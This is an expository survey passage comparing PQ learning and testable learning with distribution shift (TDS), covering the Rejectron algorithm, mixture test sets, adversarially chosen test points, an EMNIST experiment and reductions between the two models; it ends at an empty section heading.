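# Rejecting single test points or whole test sets: reductions and separations between PQ learning and testable learning with distribution shift

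## The two models: rejecting single points and rejecting whole test sets

Supervised learning uses labelled examples to find a classifier that labels new points correctly. The standard theory, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, assumes that the examples and the new points come from the same distribution. In practice they often do not, which is called distribution shift. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system trained on images made before 2019 to recognise abnormal lung scans. It may miss abnormalities caused by COVID-19, since no training image showed them.

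A learner that faces such a shift can protect itself by declining to answer. Goldwasser and colleagues introduced PQ learning, in which the learner labels some test points and abstains on others (P and Q stand for the training and test distributions). *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) introduced the model of that name, or TDS learning, in which the learner examines the test set as a whole and labels either all of it or none. Refusing a whole test set is cruder than refusing single points, but whether it is easier to compute depends on what the learner may assume about the training data. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proved that if the learner may assume nothing, the two models are equivalent up to polynomial factors.

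### The setting

The inputs are points in a domain X, such as d-dimensional space. The learner receives labelled points from the training distribution P and unlabelled points from the test distribution Q. The label of a point x is f(x), which is either −1 or +1. The labelling rule f is the same for both distributions, and only the distribution of the inputs changes, which is called covariate shift. The learner knows in advance that f belongs to a set of functions C, called the concept class.

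Halfspaces are the class that appears most often in this literature. A halfspace labels a point by which side of a hyperplane it lies on, f(x) = sign(w·x − τ), and it is homogeneous if τ = 0, so that the hyperplane passes through the origin. The examples below use threshold functions, which are the halfspaces on the real line that assign −1 to every point below some threshold t and +1 to every point from t upwards.

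P(A) and Q(A) denote the probability of an event A under the training and test distributions, so the test error of a classifier h is Q(h ≠ f). Data are realizable if some function in C labels all training and test points correctly. In the agnostic setting, there may be no such function, and labels may be noisy or follow different rules in training and test. The usual measure of how far data are from realizable is λ, the smallest sum of training and test error that any single function in C achieves. For realizable data, λ = 0.

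### What goes wrong when the learner must label everything

Let P be uniform on [0, 1) and Q uniform on [1, 2), let C be the threshold functions, and suppose that every training label is −1. The true threshold may be 1, which makes every test label +1, or 2, which makes every test label −1. The learner sees the same data in both cases, however large the sample is. The test errors of any classifier it outputs add up to 1 across the two cases, so the classifier mislabels at least half of the test points in at least one of them.

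In this example P and Q do not overlap, but learning can also fail when they are similar. Earlier work had shown that learning is possible when λ is small and P and Q give similar probability to every region on which two functions of the class disagree. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that neither condition is enough by itself, even if covariate shift also holds. If either one is missing, then for every learner and every pair of sample sizes there is a labelling rule under which the learner errs on at least half of the test distribution, with probability at least one half.

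One of their constructions shows that similar training and test inputs do not ensure low test error without a small λ. It divides the unit interval into steps of tiny length ξ. Training points lie on the odd multiples of ξ and all have one label, while test points lie on the even multiples and all have the other. No interval contains noticeably more of one kind than the other, and a threshold function can fit each set perfectly on its own. Covariate shift holds trivially because no point appears in both sets. Yet the threshold that is best on the training data errs on at least a fraction 1 − ξ of the test data.

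A practitioner can hardly check the two sufficient conditions. λ depends on test labels that the learner never sees. Unlabelled samples are enough to estimate the distance between the distributions, but all known algorithms for computing it take exponential time even for halfspaces (Klivans and colleagues, 2024). Ben-David and Urner showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even in the realizable case, where some function in a small class fits the test data perfectly, and under very strong assumptions relating the two distributions, the number of samples needed grows without bound as the domain grows. A guarantee that holds for arbitrary P and Q therefore has to let the learner decline to answer.

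### PQ learning

A PQ learner outputs a classifier h and a selector g. The selector assigns to each point x the value g(x) = 1, meaning that the learner labels x with h(x), or g(x) = 0, meaning that it abstains. With probability at least 1 − δ over the samples, and for every P, every Q and every f in C, the pair must satisfy

Q(h ≠ f and g = 1) ≤ ε (accuracy),

P(g = 0) ≤ ε (rejection rate).

The learner labels a test point wrongly with probability at most ε, and it abstains on a fresh point from the training distribution with probability at most ε. Goldwasser and colleagues originally bounded the sum of these two probabilities by ε, which differs from the form above by at most a factor of two. A separate bound η on the rejection rate is sometimes useful. Either condition alone is trivial to meet, the first by always abstaining and the second by never abstaining.

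It looks odd at first that the second condition concerns training points, since the user wants labels for test points. But no learner can promise to label most of the test set. If Q lives entirely where the training data are uninformative, as in the example with [0, 1) and [1, 2), abstaining on everything is the only safe course. What the learner can promise is to go on labelling points of the kind it trained on. From this a bound on the test points follows, one that weakens as the shift grows:

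Q(g = 0) ≤ P(g = 0) + TV(P, Q).

TV(P, Q) is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. The inequality holds because "the selector abstains" is one such event. If P = Q, the learner abstains on at most an ε fraction of the test points. If P and Q do not overlap, the distance is 1 and the inequality is trivial.

The learner also needs to see the unlabelled test points before it fixes the selector. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with intervals on the line, where f is +1 on some interval [a, b] and −1 elsewhere. Suppose that all n training labels are −1. The true interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training points, so without further information a safe selector would have to abstain in every gap, which means almost everywhere. Given n test points, the learner can abstain only in gaps that contain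 more than k of them and predict −1 in all the others. The true interval contains no training point, so it lies inside a single gap, and the learner errs on at most k test points. Fewer than n/k gaps can contain more than k test points, and each gap has probability of roughly 1/n under P, up to a logarithmic factor, so the rejection rate is about 1/k. Setting k near √n brings both the error rate and the rejection rate to about 1/√n.

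Rejectron, the algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, achieves the same rate in general. It first trains a classifier h. It then searches the class for a function that agrees with h on the training points but disagrees with it on many test points, abstains wherever the two differ, and repeats the search until it finds no more such functions. For a class of VC dimension v (the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way), error and rejection both fall to about √(v/n) with n training and n test points. Without shift, ordinary learning achieves about v/n. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for arbitrary P and Q, so the gap between the two rates is unavoidable in general.

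So the bottleneck in Rejectron is its searches, not the amount of data. Each one requires finding the function in C that makes the fewest mistakes on an arbitrary labelled set, which is NP-hard even for very simple classes. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, later showed that a weaker subroutine, a learner for data with one-sided noise, is enough. From here on, "hard" and "easy" refer to running time unless stated otherwise.

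### TDS learning

A TDS learner receives the same data and outputs either REJECT, or ACCEPT together with a classifier h. It must satisfy two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

if the learner accepts, then Q(h ≠ f) ≤ ε (soundness);

if P = Q, then the learner accepts (completeness).

In testable learning with distribution shift, there is no selector, so by accepting, the learner guarantees that h has low error on the whole of Q. Soundness must hold for every test distribution, but completeness applies only when Q equals P. If they differ, the learner may reject even if h would have done well on Q. Completeness is demanding only in combination with soundness, because the learner must accept when there is no shift while still rejecting any Q on which h would do badly.

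In the agnostic setting, the soundness condition is Q(h ≠ y) ≤ O(λ) + ε, where y is the true test label. Some dependence on λ is unavoidable because the test inputs can have the same distribution as the training inputs while every label is flipped. The learner cannot detect the flip, and completeness requires it to accept.

The learner cannot validate h on fresh test data, because it never sees a test label. For the same reason, it takes some work even to lower the failure probability δ of a given TDS learner. The usual method, running the learner several times and keeping the output that does best, would require test labels. Testing directly whether P = Q and rejecting otherwise would be sound, but such tests need a number of samples exponential in the dimension, even in simple cases. An efficient TDS learner therefore has to check a condition that is weaker than P = Q but still ensures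 that its own classifier has low error on the test distribution.

### An example on the line

Consider threshold functions again, with P uniform on [0, 1], the true threshold t near 0.5, and 100 training points. Suppose the largest point labeled −1 is 0.49 and the smallest labeled +1 is 0.51, a typical gap for a sample of this size. The data are then consistent with any t between these values. Let h have its threshold at 0.50, and let the permitted error be ε = 0.03.

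| Test distribution Q | TV(P, Q) | Largest possible test error of h | What a PQ learner may output | What a TDS learner may output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 0 | 0.01 | h everywhere, or h with abstention in the gap | ACCEPT with h |
| Uniform on [0, 2] | 0.5 | 0.005 | h everywhere; it may also abstain in the gap, above 1, or both | ACCEPT with h, or REJECT |
| Uniform on [0.4, 0.6] | 0.8 | 0.05 | h with abstention in the gap | REJECT, unless it obtains more training data |

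With Q uniform on [0, 2], half of the test points lie above 1, where there are no training points. These points are harmless because every threshold function that fits the training data labels them +1. A PQ learner may still abstain on all of them without raising its rejection rate on the training distribution, since points above 1 have probability zero under P. If it also abstains in the gap, its rejection rate is 0.02 on the training distribution and 0.51 on the test distribution, just inside the bound of 0.02 + 0.5. A TDS learner may also detect the shift and reject the test set. If the concept class were intervals instead, the right-hand end of the positive region could be anywhere from 1 upwards. The PQ learner would then have to abstain on most of the points above 1, and the TDS learner would have to reject.

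With Q uniform on [0.4, 0.6] the situation reverses. Every test point lies well inside the range of the training data, but the test distribution is five times as dense around the threshold, so the possible error of h is five times as large. The PQ learner abstains between 0.49 and 0.51, which gives up 2 per cent of training points and 10 per cent of test points, and it labels everything else correctly. The TDS learner cannot certify an error of 0.03 from these data. With 1,000 training points the gap would shrink to about 0.002 and the possible error of h to about 0.005, and the learner could accept. But no fixed sample size is enough for every Q, since Q can always be concentrated closer to the threshold. If Q lies wholly inside the gap, both learners refuse the entire test set, the PQ learner by abstaining on every point and the TDS learner by rejecting the set.

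Kalai and Kanade give a four-point example in the plane where a PQ learner can label half of the test set but a TDS learner has to reject all of it. Let C be the homogeneous halfspaces. Let P be uniform on a unit vector u and its opposite −u, and let Q be uniform on u, −u and a second pair v, −v in another direction. The labels of u and −u are known from training, but they don't determine the labels of v and −v, because a line through the origin can separate the second pair either way round. A PQ learner abstains on v and −v and labels u and −u without error, and its rejection rate on P is zero. A TDS learner must either label all four points or reject the test set. The second pair has two possible labellings, and any classifier's test errors under the two add up to at least 1/2, so one of them gives an error of at least 1/4. If ε is less than 1/4, the learner therefore has to reject the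 whole test set, including the half it could have labelled correctly.

### Testable agnostic learning, which involves no shift

TDS learning is easily confused with an older model, testable learning, because of its name. Fast algorithms for agnostic learning of halfspaces and similar classes assume that the inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian. If the assumption is false, the error guarantee no longer holds, and the user gets no warning. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, proposed pairing such a learner with a tester. Whatever the data distribution, it should be unlikely that the tester accepts and the learner's error is more than ε above that of the best function in the class. If the inputs follow the assumed distribution, the tester should probably accept.

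In testable agnostic learning, training and test points come from the same distribution, and the tester examines an assumption about the training data. A TDS learner instead compares samples from two sources. The difference is clearest on realizable data, where testable agnostic learning is trivial because the learner can check its classifier on labelled examples it has set aside. A TDS learner has no such check, so the full difficulty of TDS learning remains. If the learner assumes nothing about the training distribution, there is no assumption to test and testable agnostic learning becomes ordinary agnostic learning, but a TDS learner must still deal with an arbitrary test distribution Q.

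The two models do share a technique, moment comparison. No finite sample can verify in total variation distance that a distribution is Gaussian, and for the uniform distribution on {0, 1}^d the task takes on the order of 2^(d/2) samples. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's tester compares only low-degree moments, which are averages of products of a few coordinates, with those of a Gaussian, and this suffices for halfspaces. The tester and learner together run in time of about d^(1/ε⁴), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, compared with about d^(1/ε²) for the best agnostic learner that assumes a Gaussian distribution without testing for it. Later work closed that gap. Klivans and colleagues (2024) also compare moments in several of their TDS learners, but between the test sample and the known training distribution.

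### Reductions, separations and the role of the training distribution

Theorists use reductions to compare learning models. A black-box reduction from PQ learning to TDS learning is a procedure that performs PQ learning by calling any TDS learner on inputs the procedure chooses, without using the learner's internal workings. Its overhead consists of the number of calls, the extra samples and any loss in ε or δ. If the overhead is polynomial, every efficient TDS learner yields an efficient PQ learner for the same class, so a class with no efficient PQ learner has no efficient TDS learner either. Two models are computationally equivalent if efficient reductions exist in both directions.

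A computational separation is evidence that no efficient reduction exists. It consists of a class, and often a particular training distribution, for which one task has a reasonably fast algorithm while every algorithm for the other task is much slower. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved a separation between agnostic learning and their own model, using monotone functions. A function on {0, 1}^d is monotone if changing a coordinate from 0 to 1 never turns a positive label into a negative one. Under the uniform distribution, agnostic learning of monotone functions takes roughly 2^√d time, but any tester-learner pair for them needs at least 2^(cd) time for some constant c > 0. Therefore, no general method can turn agnostic learners into tester-learner pairs with little extra running time.

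Some separations rest on conjecture. Kalai and Kanade place PQ learning strictly between PAC learning and agnostic learning in difficulty, assuming that two long-studied problems have no efficient algorithm: learning parity functions from noisy labels, and PAC learning of DNF formulas (ORs of ANDs of simple conditions). If either problem had an efficient algorithm, the argument for the corresponding part of the ranking would no longer hold.

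The relation between PQ and TDS learning can also depend on whether the learner is distribution-free or distribution-specific. A distribution-free learner must succeed for every training distribution, while a distribution-specific learner need only succeed for one, such as the standard Gaussian. In both cases the test distribution is arbitrary. The distinction matters for reductions because they tend to run the given learner on modified data. For example, a reduction may split the domain into regions and run the learner on each region separately. A distribution-free learner keeps its guarantee there, because the training distribution restricted to a region is another training distribution. But a Gaussian restricted to a region is no longer Gaussian, so the guarantee of a learner built for Gaussian data no longer applies. An equivalence between distribution-free models may therefore not hold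 for a fixed training distribution, which is the setting for most of the known efficient algorithms.

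## Test sets in which only some points are out of distribution

Distribution shift often affects only part of a test set. A hospital may send 90 scans of familiar conditions for every 10 that show a new disease. To model this, let the test distribution be a mixture,

Q = (1 − α)P + αR,

where P is the training distribution, R is any distribution at all, and α is the share of test points that come from R. Below, "clean" points are those from P and "foreign" points those from R. The learner knows neither α nor R, and it cannot see which points are foreign. One rule f still labels everything.

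### What each model guarantees on a mixture

The error bound of a PQ learner holds for every test distribution, so it holds for this one. The learner mislabels at most an ε fraction of all test points. To bound the abstentions, split them by source:

Q(g = 0) = (1 − α)P(g = 0) + αR(g = 0) ≤ (1 − α)ε + α.

The selector abstains on at most a fraction ε of the clean points and, at worst, on every foreign point. With α = 0.10 and ε = 0.02, it abstains on at most 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 11.8 per cent of the test set. The learner therefore labels at least 88.2 per cent of the test set, and at least 86.2 per cent of the test set is labelled correctly.

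A TDS learner is required to accept only when Q = P. If R differs from P, any α above zero makes Q differ from P, and the learner may reject the whole test set, including the clean points. However, when α is very small, a finite sample will usually contain no points from R. With 1,000 test points and α = 0.00001, this is true of 99 per cent of samples, and a learner that accepts clean samples must accept these. Once α is several times larger than one divided by the sample size, the definition no longer requires the learner to accept.

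For larger α, the learner may have to reject, as in the earlier four-point example. If two functions in the class agree on all clean points and disagree on all foreign ones, any classifier has a test error of at least α/2 under one of them. A TDS learner therefore has to reject if α/2 exceeds ε. For ε = 0.02, this means any α above 4 per cent.

The table gives the guarantees for ε = 0.02. The third column shows the largest share of wrong labels among the points that the PQ learner labels.

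| Foreign share α | PQ: abstains on at most | PQ: wrong among labelled points, at most | TDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | Must accept |
| 1% | 3.0% | 2.1% | May reject |
| 10% | 11.8% | 2.3% | May reject; must do so if the foreign labels are undetermined |
| 50% | 51.0% | 4.1% | As for 10% |
| 90% | 90.2% | 20.4% | As for 10% |
| 97% | 97.1% | 68.0% | As for 10% |

### Why a moment test overreacts

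Several of the known TDS learners decide by comparing the moments of the test sample with those of the training distribution. Let P be a standard Gaussian, so that each coordinate has second moment 1, and place 0.1 per cent of the test points at distance 100 along the first coordinate. The second moment of that coordinate becomes

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100² ≈ 11,

and its fourth moment rises from 3 to about 100,000. Any test that requires the moments to match closely will reject. Yet the total variation distance between P and Q is at most 0.001, and the distant points can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the error of any classifier.

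These learners overreact because their proofs bound the error by the average of a squared polynomial over the test distribution. A few distant points can make that average very large, even though a wrong label counts the same wherever the point lies. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) note in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that a test of moments up to degree k can reject distributions within ε/d^O(k) of the training distribution, a distance that shrinks quickly as the dimension d grows.

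This defect comes from the test, not from the TDS model. By filtering out outliers, Goel and colleagues obtain TDS learners that accept any test distribution within total variation distance O(ε) of P. But by the two-function argument above, no TDS learner can always tolerate a share of out-of-distribution points above 2ε. A better test can therefore accept a test set with 0.1 per cent of stray points, but not one with 10 per cent of points whose labels the training data do not determine.

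### Why smaller batches do not help

Splitting the test set into batches and running the TDS learner on each, in the hope that it rejects only the batches with foreign points, helps little if those points are scattered at random, because nearly every batch then contains some. With α = 1 per cent and batches of 1,000 points, a batch has no foreign points with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. The user would need on average about 23,000 batches, or 23 million test points, to get one clean batch.

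Smaller batches are more likely to contain no out-of-distribution points, with probability 37 per cent for 100 points and 90 per cent for 10. But 10 points are far too few to detect a shift in many dimensions, or to certify an error of 2 per cent, since a single mistake is 10 per cent of the batch. The more basic problem is that every random batch is a sample from the same distribution Q. The learner has to decide each time whether its classifier is accurate on Q, and it has less evidence than the whole sample would give. Each run also adds another chance of a false acceptance.

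Batches help when foreign points arrive together, for instance from one hospital or on one day, because the remaining batches are clean. If the foreign points are scattered, the user has to divide the test points by region of the domain. Klivans and colleagues do this when they convert TDS learners into PQ learners, using boosting to find suitable regions.

### What the PQ guarantee leaves open

The definition of PQ learning penalises wrong labels, so the learner need not abstain on an out-of-distribution point that it labels correctly, such as the test points above 1 in the earlier threshold example. A PQ selector is therefore not a detector of out-of-distribution points. For example, a user can't conclude from a low abstention rate that no new disease has appeared.

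The definition also counts errors as a fraction of the whole test set, including the points on which the learner abstains. This matters much more when few points are clean than when most are. Let α = 0.97 and ε = 0.02. The learner may abstain on all foreign points and on 2 per cent of the clean ones, which leaves it labelling 0.03 × 0.98 = 2.94 per cent of the test set. It may still mislabel 2 per cent of the test set, so up to 0.02/0.0294, or about 68 per cent, of the labels it gives may be wrong.

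All of those wrong labels would fall on clean points, so the classifier would be failing on the distribution it trained on. The definition allows this, because it bounds the error under Q but only the rejection rate under P. Goldwasser and colleagues remedy this by mixing fresh unlabelled points from P into the test sample. If half of the sample comes from P and the learner runs with ε = 0.01, its errors on P and Q add up to at most 0.02. In the worst case, the wrong labels then fall on foreign points. These also add to the number of labelled points, so the possible share of wrong labels drops from 68 to about 40 per cent. The same method extends a PQ learner to several test distributions, but requires a smaller ε.

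The user can at least detect this problem without test labels, by estimating the share A of the test distribution that the learner labels. At most a fraction ε/A of those labels are wrong. Keeping the share of wrong labels near 2 per cent when α = 0.97 would require ε of about 0.0006. The amount of data in the general guarantee grows as 1/ε², so this takes roughly 1,100 times as much data as ε = 0.02.

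The guarantee for clean points is also limited. The selector may abstain on 2 per cent of the training distribution P, and the definition does not require these abstentions to be spread evenly. The selector could therefore abstain on every member of a subgroup that makes up 2 per cent of P. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that unequal abstention can harm the affected groups, and that abstaining should not replace collecting representative data.

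The calculation for mixtures also assumes that the clean points follow P itself, not just that they resemble some of the training points. In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, the training images show 100 species of mushroom and the test images show nine of these species and one new one, with every species equally common within each set. Only 10 per cent of the test images are new, but the total variation distance is 0.91, because each familiar species is ten times as common as in training. A selector that never abstains on P abstains on at most 10 per cent of these test images. But if it may abstain on 2 per cent of P, it can reject two whole species, and if both are among the nine, it abstains on another 20 per cent of the test set. In general, where the test distribution is at most Λ times as dense as the training distribution, a selector that abstains on at most a fraction ε of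 P abstains on at most a fraction Λε of the test set.

### Rejectron, step by step

Rejectron, the first PQ algorithm, receives n labelled training points, n unlabelled test points and a tolerance ε. It proceeds as follows.

1. Fit a classifier h from the class C to the training data. If the data are realizable, h makes no training errors.
2. Search C for the function c with the highest score. The score is the share of test points, among those not yet rejected, on which c and h disagree, minus n + 1 times the share of training points on which they disagree.
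3. If the best score is at most ε, stop. Otherwise reject every point x with c(x) ≠ h(x), and return to step 2.

The factor n + 1 makes a single disagreement on the training data outweigh any possible gain on the test data, so the search returns only functions that agree with h on every training point.

Threshold functions again provide an example. Suppose P is uniform on [0, 1], there are no training points between 0.49 and 0.51, and h has its threshold at 0.50. The test set contains 900 clean points and 100 foreign points, all at 0.505, and ε = 0.02. The function with threshold 0.51 fits the training data and disagrees with h between 0.50 and 0.51. About 9 clean points and all 100 foreign points lie there, so the function's score is 0.109 and Rejectron rejects the interval. Only about 9 test points lie between 0.49 and 0.50, so no remaining function scores above 0.02 and the algorithm stops.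 The rejected interval contains 1 per cent of the training distribution, and at most 0.9 per cent of the test labels are wrong. Without the foreign points, Rejectron would have rejected nothing. If the foreign points were at 0.9, it would have accepted them all, since every threshold that fits the training data labels them +1.

The error is small because the true rule f is in C and agrees with h on the training data. If h mislabelled accepted points making up more than an ε fraction of the test set, f would score above ε and the search could not have stopped. Each round rejects more than an ε fraction of the test points, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, or fewer than 50 for ε = 0.02.

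Rejectron never rejects a training point, and its selector compares h with fewer than 1/ε other functions. With high probability, a rule this simple that accepts all n training points also accepts most new points from P. This bounds the rejection rate on P by about v/(nε), where v is the VC dimension. A smaller ε therefore lowers the error bound but raises the rejection bound, and the two balance near √(v/n).

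The constants in these bounds are large. For v = 10, lowering the proven bound on the rejection rate to 0.02 requires about three million training points and as many test points, and the bound on the error is then 0.04.

Noise weakens the bounds much further. Suppose the best function in C errs on 2 per cent of the labels in both training and test, and the learner is given this figure. Even with unlimited data, Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee for Rejectron allows an error of 44 per cent and a rejection rate of 80 per cent. They also prove that for some classes no learner can bring the sum of error and rejection below √(η/8), where η is the noise rate. In this example, that lower bound is 5 per cent.

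The computationally demanding searches in step 2 are calls to an oracle for empirical risk minimisation, which finds the function in C with the fewest mistakes on a given labelled data set. For each search, the algorithm builds an artificial data set in which every training point appears n + 1 times with the label h gives it, and every test point not yet rejected appears once with the opposite label. The function with the fewest mistakes on this set has the highest score. Each round needs only one call. Usually no function in C fits all the artificial labels, so the oracle must handle inconsistent labels even though the real data contain no noise.

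This requirement remains even when the training distribution is well behaved, because the test points in the artificial set can lie anywhere. Later algorithms for particular training distributions, including those of Goel and colleagues and of *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), avoid the oracle by using low-degree polynomials to filter out suspicious regions.

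### An adversary who picks individual test points

Unlike a mixture, which adds out-of-distribution points at random, a spammer chooses them. If a classifier misclassifies even one example, an adversary who finds it can submit it repeatedly until the test error is close to 100 per cent. A selector fixed in advance offers no protection if it accepts that example. A learner given the test set can detect that unusually many points lie where its classifier is uncertain.

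Rejectron works unchanged against such an adversary. The learner first fits h. Then n test points are drawn from P, and the adversary, knowing P, f, h, the training data and the algorithm, replaces as many of them as it likes. The labelling rule stays the same. The learner receives the altered test set without being told which points have changed, and chooses which to reject. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with high probability, for every possible alteration at once, the learner mislabels at most an ε fraction of the altered set and rejects at most an ε fraction of the original points. Here ε is again of order √(v/n).

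If the adversary replaces a fraction α of the test points, the learner abstains on at most α + ε of the test set. With α = 0.10 and ε = 0.02, this bound is 12 per cent, compared with 11.8 per cent for a random mixture. It is higher because the adversary can avoid replacing the original points on which the learner will abstain.

An anonymous NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Goldwasser and colleagues objected that a realistic adversary would also know which points the learner accepts and would pick its examples from among them. This knowledge doesn't help the adversary within the model, because the learner chooses its selector after seeing the test set and the guarantee covers every test set. The objection does apply if the selector stays in use afterwards, because an adversary can then probe it and target its errors. The learner would therefore have to repeat the selection for each new test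 set, which suits a daily review of uploaded images better than a filter that must decide on each image immediately.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, obtain better rates under a different measure of success, in which a wrong label adds 1 to the loss and an abstention adds a fixed amount c. They choose the abstentions that minimise the worst-case total loss over all functions consistent with the training data. If the adversary alters a share α of the test points, the average loss is at most cα plus a term of order v/n, up to a logarithmic factor. A learner that knew which points the adversary had altered, and abstained on exactly those, would have essentially the same guarantee.

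For v = 10 and n = 100,000, the additional term is about 0.004, while the corresponding PQ bounds for Rejectron are about 0.10 for rejection and 0.20 for error. The PQ bounds are therefore larger partly because PQ learning requires a separate guarantee for fresh points from P, which Kalai and Kanade do not optimise for directly. Their method for classification still needs the same kind of oracle as Rejectron.

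### The experiment on handwritten letters

In 2020, Goldwasser and colleagues tested rejecting single points on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten character images. They trained on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters (a, d, e, h, l, n, r and t) and built two test sets of 48,000 images each. Half of each test set was lower-case letters they had held back from training, so α was 0.5.

The other half of the "natural" test set consisted of capitals of the same eight letters. The "adversarial" set contained, for each letter, 3,000 copies of the first held-back image that the classifier got wrong, each with a single pixel changed by an invisible amount.

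The experiment used the simplest version of URejectron, a variant of Rejectron that chooses where to abstain without using the training labels. The full version of URejectron searches for pairs of functions that agree on the training points and disagree on many test points. The experiment instead trained a single model to tell training images from test images, and rejected the images that looked most like test images. A separate classifier labelled the rest. This classifier was either a random forest or a small neural network, which had error rates of 3.6 and 1.3 per cent respectively on ordinary lower-case letters.

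Goldwasser and colleagues report that, with a suitable cut-off, this procedure rejected few training-type letters and had low error on the test images it accepted. They plot these results as curves but don't give the numbers in the text. Error here is the share of accepted images that were labeled wrongly, which is a stricter measure than the one in the PQ definition.

The comparison method was SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from training data alone when to abstain. On the natural set it rejected 45.9 per cent of the images and had an error rate of 0.8 per cent. On the adversarial set it rejected 24.0 per cent and had a reported error rate of 76.8 per cent. Half of the images in that set are ordinary letters, on which SelectiveNet almost never errs, so the 76.8 per cent probably refers to the adversarial images alone. SelectiveNet cannot detect that the set contains 3,000 near-copies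 of one image, because it learns when to abstain without using the test set.

The experiment is weak evidence for Rejectron itself. The same reviewer pointed out that the procedure is the first thing anyone would try on a test set, and that thousands of near-copies of eight images are very easy to spot. The reviewer asked for a test of the full algorithm and for harder adversarial examples, such as blends of several misclassified images, and was not satisfied when Goldwasser and colleagues left this to future work. They explain why telling training points from test points is not enough in general. A halfspace trained to separate the two can miss a dense cluster of test points close to the training data, whereas Rejectron would find a halfspace that fits the training labels and gives the cluster a different label. The follow-up by Kalai and Kanade contains no experiments.

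## From per-point rejection to a verdict on the whole test set

Any PQ learner yields a TDS learner with little extra work. If the selector abstains on few test points, the classifier is accurate on nearly all of the test distribution, and the TDS learner can accept. If the selector abstains on many, the test distribution must differ from the training distribution, on which the selector rarely abstains, so the TDS learner may reject. Klivans and colleagues gave this reduction in the paper that introduced TDS learning. It remained the strongest known relation between the two models until Klivans and colleagues proved the two equivalent in 2026.

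### The conversion and its proof

To reach a test error of ε, the TDS learner proceeds as follows.

1. Split the unlabelled test points into two batches.
2. Run the PQ learner on the labelled training data and the first batch, with its error and its rejection rate both set to ε/4. It returns a classifier h and a selector g.
3. Measure the share of the second batch on which g abstains.
4. If this share is above ε/2, output REJECT. Otherwise output ACCEPT with h.

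The second batch must be large enough that, with high probability, the measured share is within ε/4 of the true share, Q(g = 0).

For soundness, note that the selector either accepts a mislabelled test point or abstains on it. Therefore

Q(h ≠ f) ≤ Q(h ≠ f and g = 1) + Q(g = 0).

The PQ guarantee limits the first term to ε/4. If the learner accepts, the measured share is at most ε/2, so the true share is at most 3ε/4. The two terms add up to at most ε.

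To prove completeness, suppose that P = Q. Then Q(g = 0) equals P(g = 0), which is at most ε/4 by the PQ guarantee. The measured share is at most ε/2, so the learner accepts.

The threshold ε/2 is midway between ε/4, the largest share of points on which the selector may abstain when there is no shift, and 3ε/4, the largest share that soundness allows. If the true share is between these values, either verdict is correct, because Q differs from P but h still has error at most ε.

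The second batch must be fresh because the selector depends on the first. Suppose P and Q are continuous distributions that do not overlap. A selector that accepts the support of P and the test points in the first batch, and abstains everywhere else, satisfies the PQ definition because finitely many points have probability zero under Q. This selector never abstains on the first batch, so a learner that reused that batch would accept the test set even if h is wrong on the entire test distribution. It would abstain on every point in a fresh batch.

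The soundness proof counts every abstention as a possible error, so the converted learner is as cautious as the selector it starts from. In the earlier example with threshold functions and Q uniform on [0, 2], a PQ learner may abstain on all points above 1. The converted learner then rejects the test set, even though h would mislabel at most 0.5 per cent of it.

### How many extra test points it takes

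Hoeffding's inequality gives the size of the second batch. For m independent yes-or-no observations, the measured share exceeds the true share by t or more with probability at most exp(−2mt²), and the same bound holds for falling short by t. Let ε = 0.1, so that t = ε/4 = 0.025, and let the permitted failure probability be 0.05. Half of this goes to the PQ learner and half to the measurement. Soundness fails only if the measured share is too low and completeness only if it is too high, so a one-sided bound is enough for each:

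m ≥ ln(1/0.025) / (2 × 0.025²) ≈ 2,951.

With 3,000 fresh test points, the learner rejects if the selector abstains on more than 150 of them.

Klivans and colleagues also run the PQ learner at ε/4 but reject above ε/3. Their soundness proof allows a true share of up to 2ε/3, which gives a total error of at most 11ε/12. For the completeness proof, this threshold leaves only the ε/12 gap between ε/4 and ε/3. The measurement must then be three times as accurate as with a threshold of ε/2, which by Hoeffding's inequality requires nine times as many points, or about 26,600 for ε = 0.1. They state the number in their theorem only as a constant times log(1/δ)/ε², so the choice of threshold changes only the constant.

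Hoeffding's inequality also requires more points than necessary here, because it doesn't account for abstentions being rare when the decision is close. A Chernoff bound does, which reduces the number of points from 2,951 to about 730 and its growth from 1/ε² to 1/ε.

In either case, the PQ learner itself needs more data than the other steps. In Rejectron's general guarantee, the amount of data grows as 1/ε², so running it at ε/4 instead of ε takes 16 times as much.

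### Why it works for a fixed training distribution

The conversion calls the PQ learner once and does not alter the training data or the test points. A PQ guarantee that holds only for a particular training distribution, such as a Gaussian, therefore still applies. As a result, every efficient PQ algorithm for a particular training distribution gives an efficient TDS algorithm for the same distribution.

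Lower bounds carry over in the opposite direction, from TDS learning to PQ learning. Klivans and colleagues prove that TDS learning of monotone functions under the uniform distribution on {−1, 1}^d takes time exponential in d, so PQ learning takes exponential time in this setting too.

Kalai and Kanade's reduction builds a PQ learner from a reliable learner, which learns from noisy labels while almost entirely avoiding one kind of error. Combined with the conversion above, it turns reliable learners into TDS learners. But the combined result holds only if the reliable learner works for every distribution, because the reduction runs it on a distribution other than the original training distribution.

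### Small shifts and noisy labels

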